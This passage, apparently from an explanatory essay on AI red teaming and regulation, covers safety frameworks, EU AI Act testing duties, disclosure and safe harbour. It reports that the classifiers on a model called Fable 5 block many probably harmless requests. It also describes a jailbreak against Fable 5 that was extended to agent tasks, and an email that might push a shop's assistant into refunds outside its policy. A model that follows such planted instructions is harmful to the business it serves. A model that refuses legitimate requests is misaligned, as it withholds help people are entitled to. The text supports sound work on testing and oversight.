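No leading model is free of known jailbreaks, so developers have to decide which risks they will accept. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, all the Forum's members have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help substantially with a serious cyberattack. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. Red teaming can help test what the model can do without safeguards, and then whether the safeguards hold.

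Fable 5 still had a known weakness after going through this process. CNAS notes that the model's documentation described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had developed within hours and, within days, extended to tasks carried out by agents. Anthropic released the model anyway, with classifiers to block harmful requests. To leave a margin for error, the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless.

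The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, finds in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Without these, a developer can ignore the results of even an excellent test.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, document that testing, and use it to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't set minimum hours of testing or a maximum attack success rate. A code of practice gives more detail on how to comply.

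Following the rules doesn't guarantee that a model is safe enough. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB-53, California's transparency law for advanced AI. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code or the law, and says it doesn't believe a company following the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

This EU duty falls on the developer of the shop's rented model. The shop has to set its own launch conditions, and should do so before it knows the results. For example, it might block the launch if any email can make the assistant issue a refund outside the policy, or if the share of valid refund requests it refuses rises by more than one percentage point. The shop should also name someone who can stop the launch without losing a bonus.

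### Security theatre and the replies to it

In their 2024 survey, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues warned that AI red teaming could become security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened afterwards. Companies had no shared standard for what to report or repair. The researchers accepted that red teaming might work well in private, but argued that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

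Outsiders can judge whether a red-teaming exercise was serious if the developer publishes who attacked, what access and budget they had, which findings it left unrepaired and how it retested the fixes. Severity scales also help, although none yet has the standing that CVSS has for software vulnerabilities. But a developer that writes its own report can still choose what to leave out.

Outside access deals with that more directly. The flaws that government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers led to repairs, including a redesign. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. But such promises are voluntary, and a developer with weaker safeguards has less reason to make them. FAR.AI, whose *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four models by the cost of breaking them, has proposed a minimum standard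 made up only of defences other developers already use, which makes it hard for a company to object that the standard is impractical.

The third reply is to protect people who find flaws without an invitation. Somebody who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Researchers have therefore asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing that follows agreed rules. Bounties offer some protection, but usually only for the subjects they cover. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks when it restored Fable 5.

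In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave describes how far the handling of jailbreak reports still is from normal practice in software security. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Even FAR.AI found that the companies disputed how severe its findings were, set their own timetables for repairs and didn't guarantee that they would act.

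The criticism is strongest when nobody outside the company can tell whether a finding changed anything. The shop could avoid this at little expense by publishing an address for reports and promising not to take action against customers who test the assistant on their own orders, provided they return any money they receive. It could also commit to telling these customers, within 30 days of a report, what it has decided to do.
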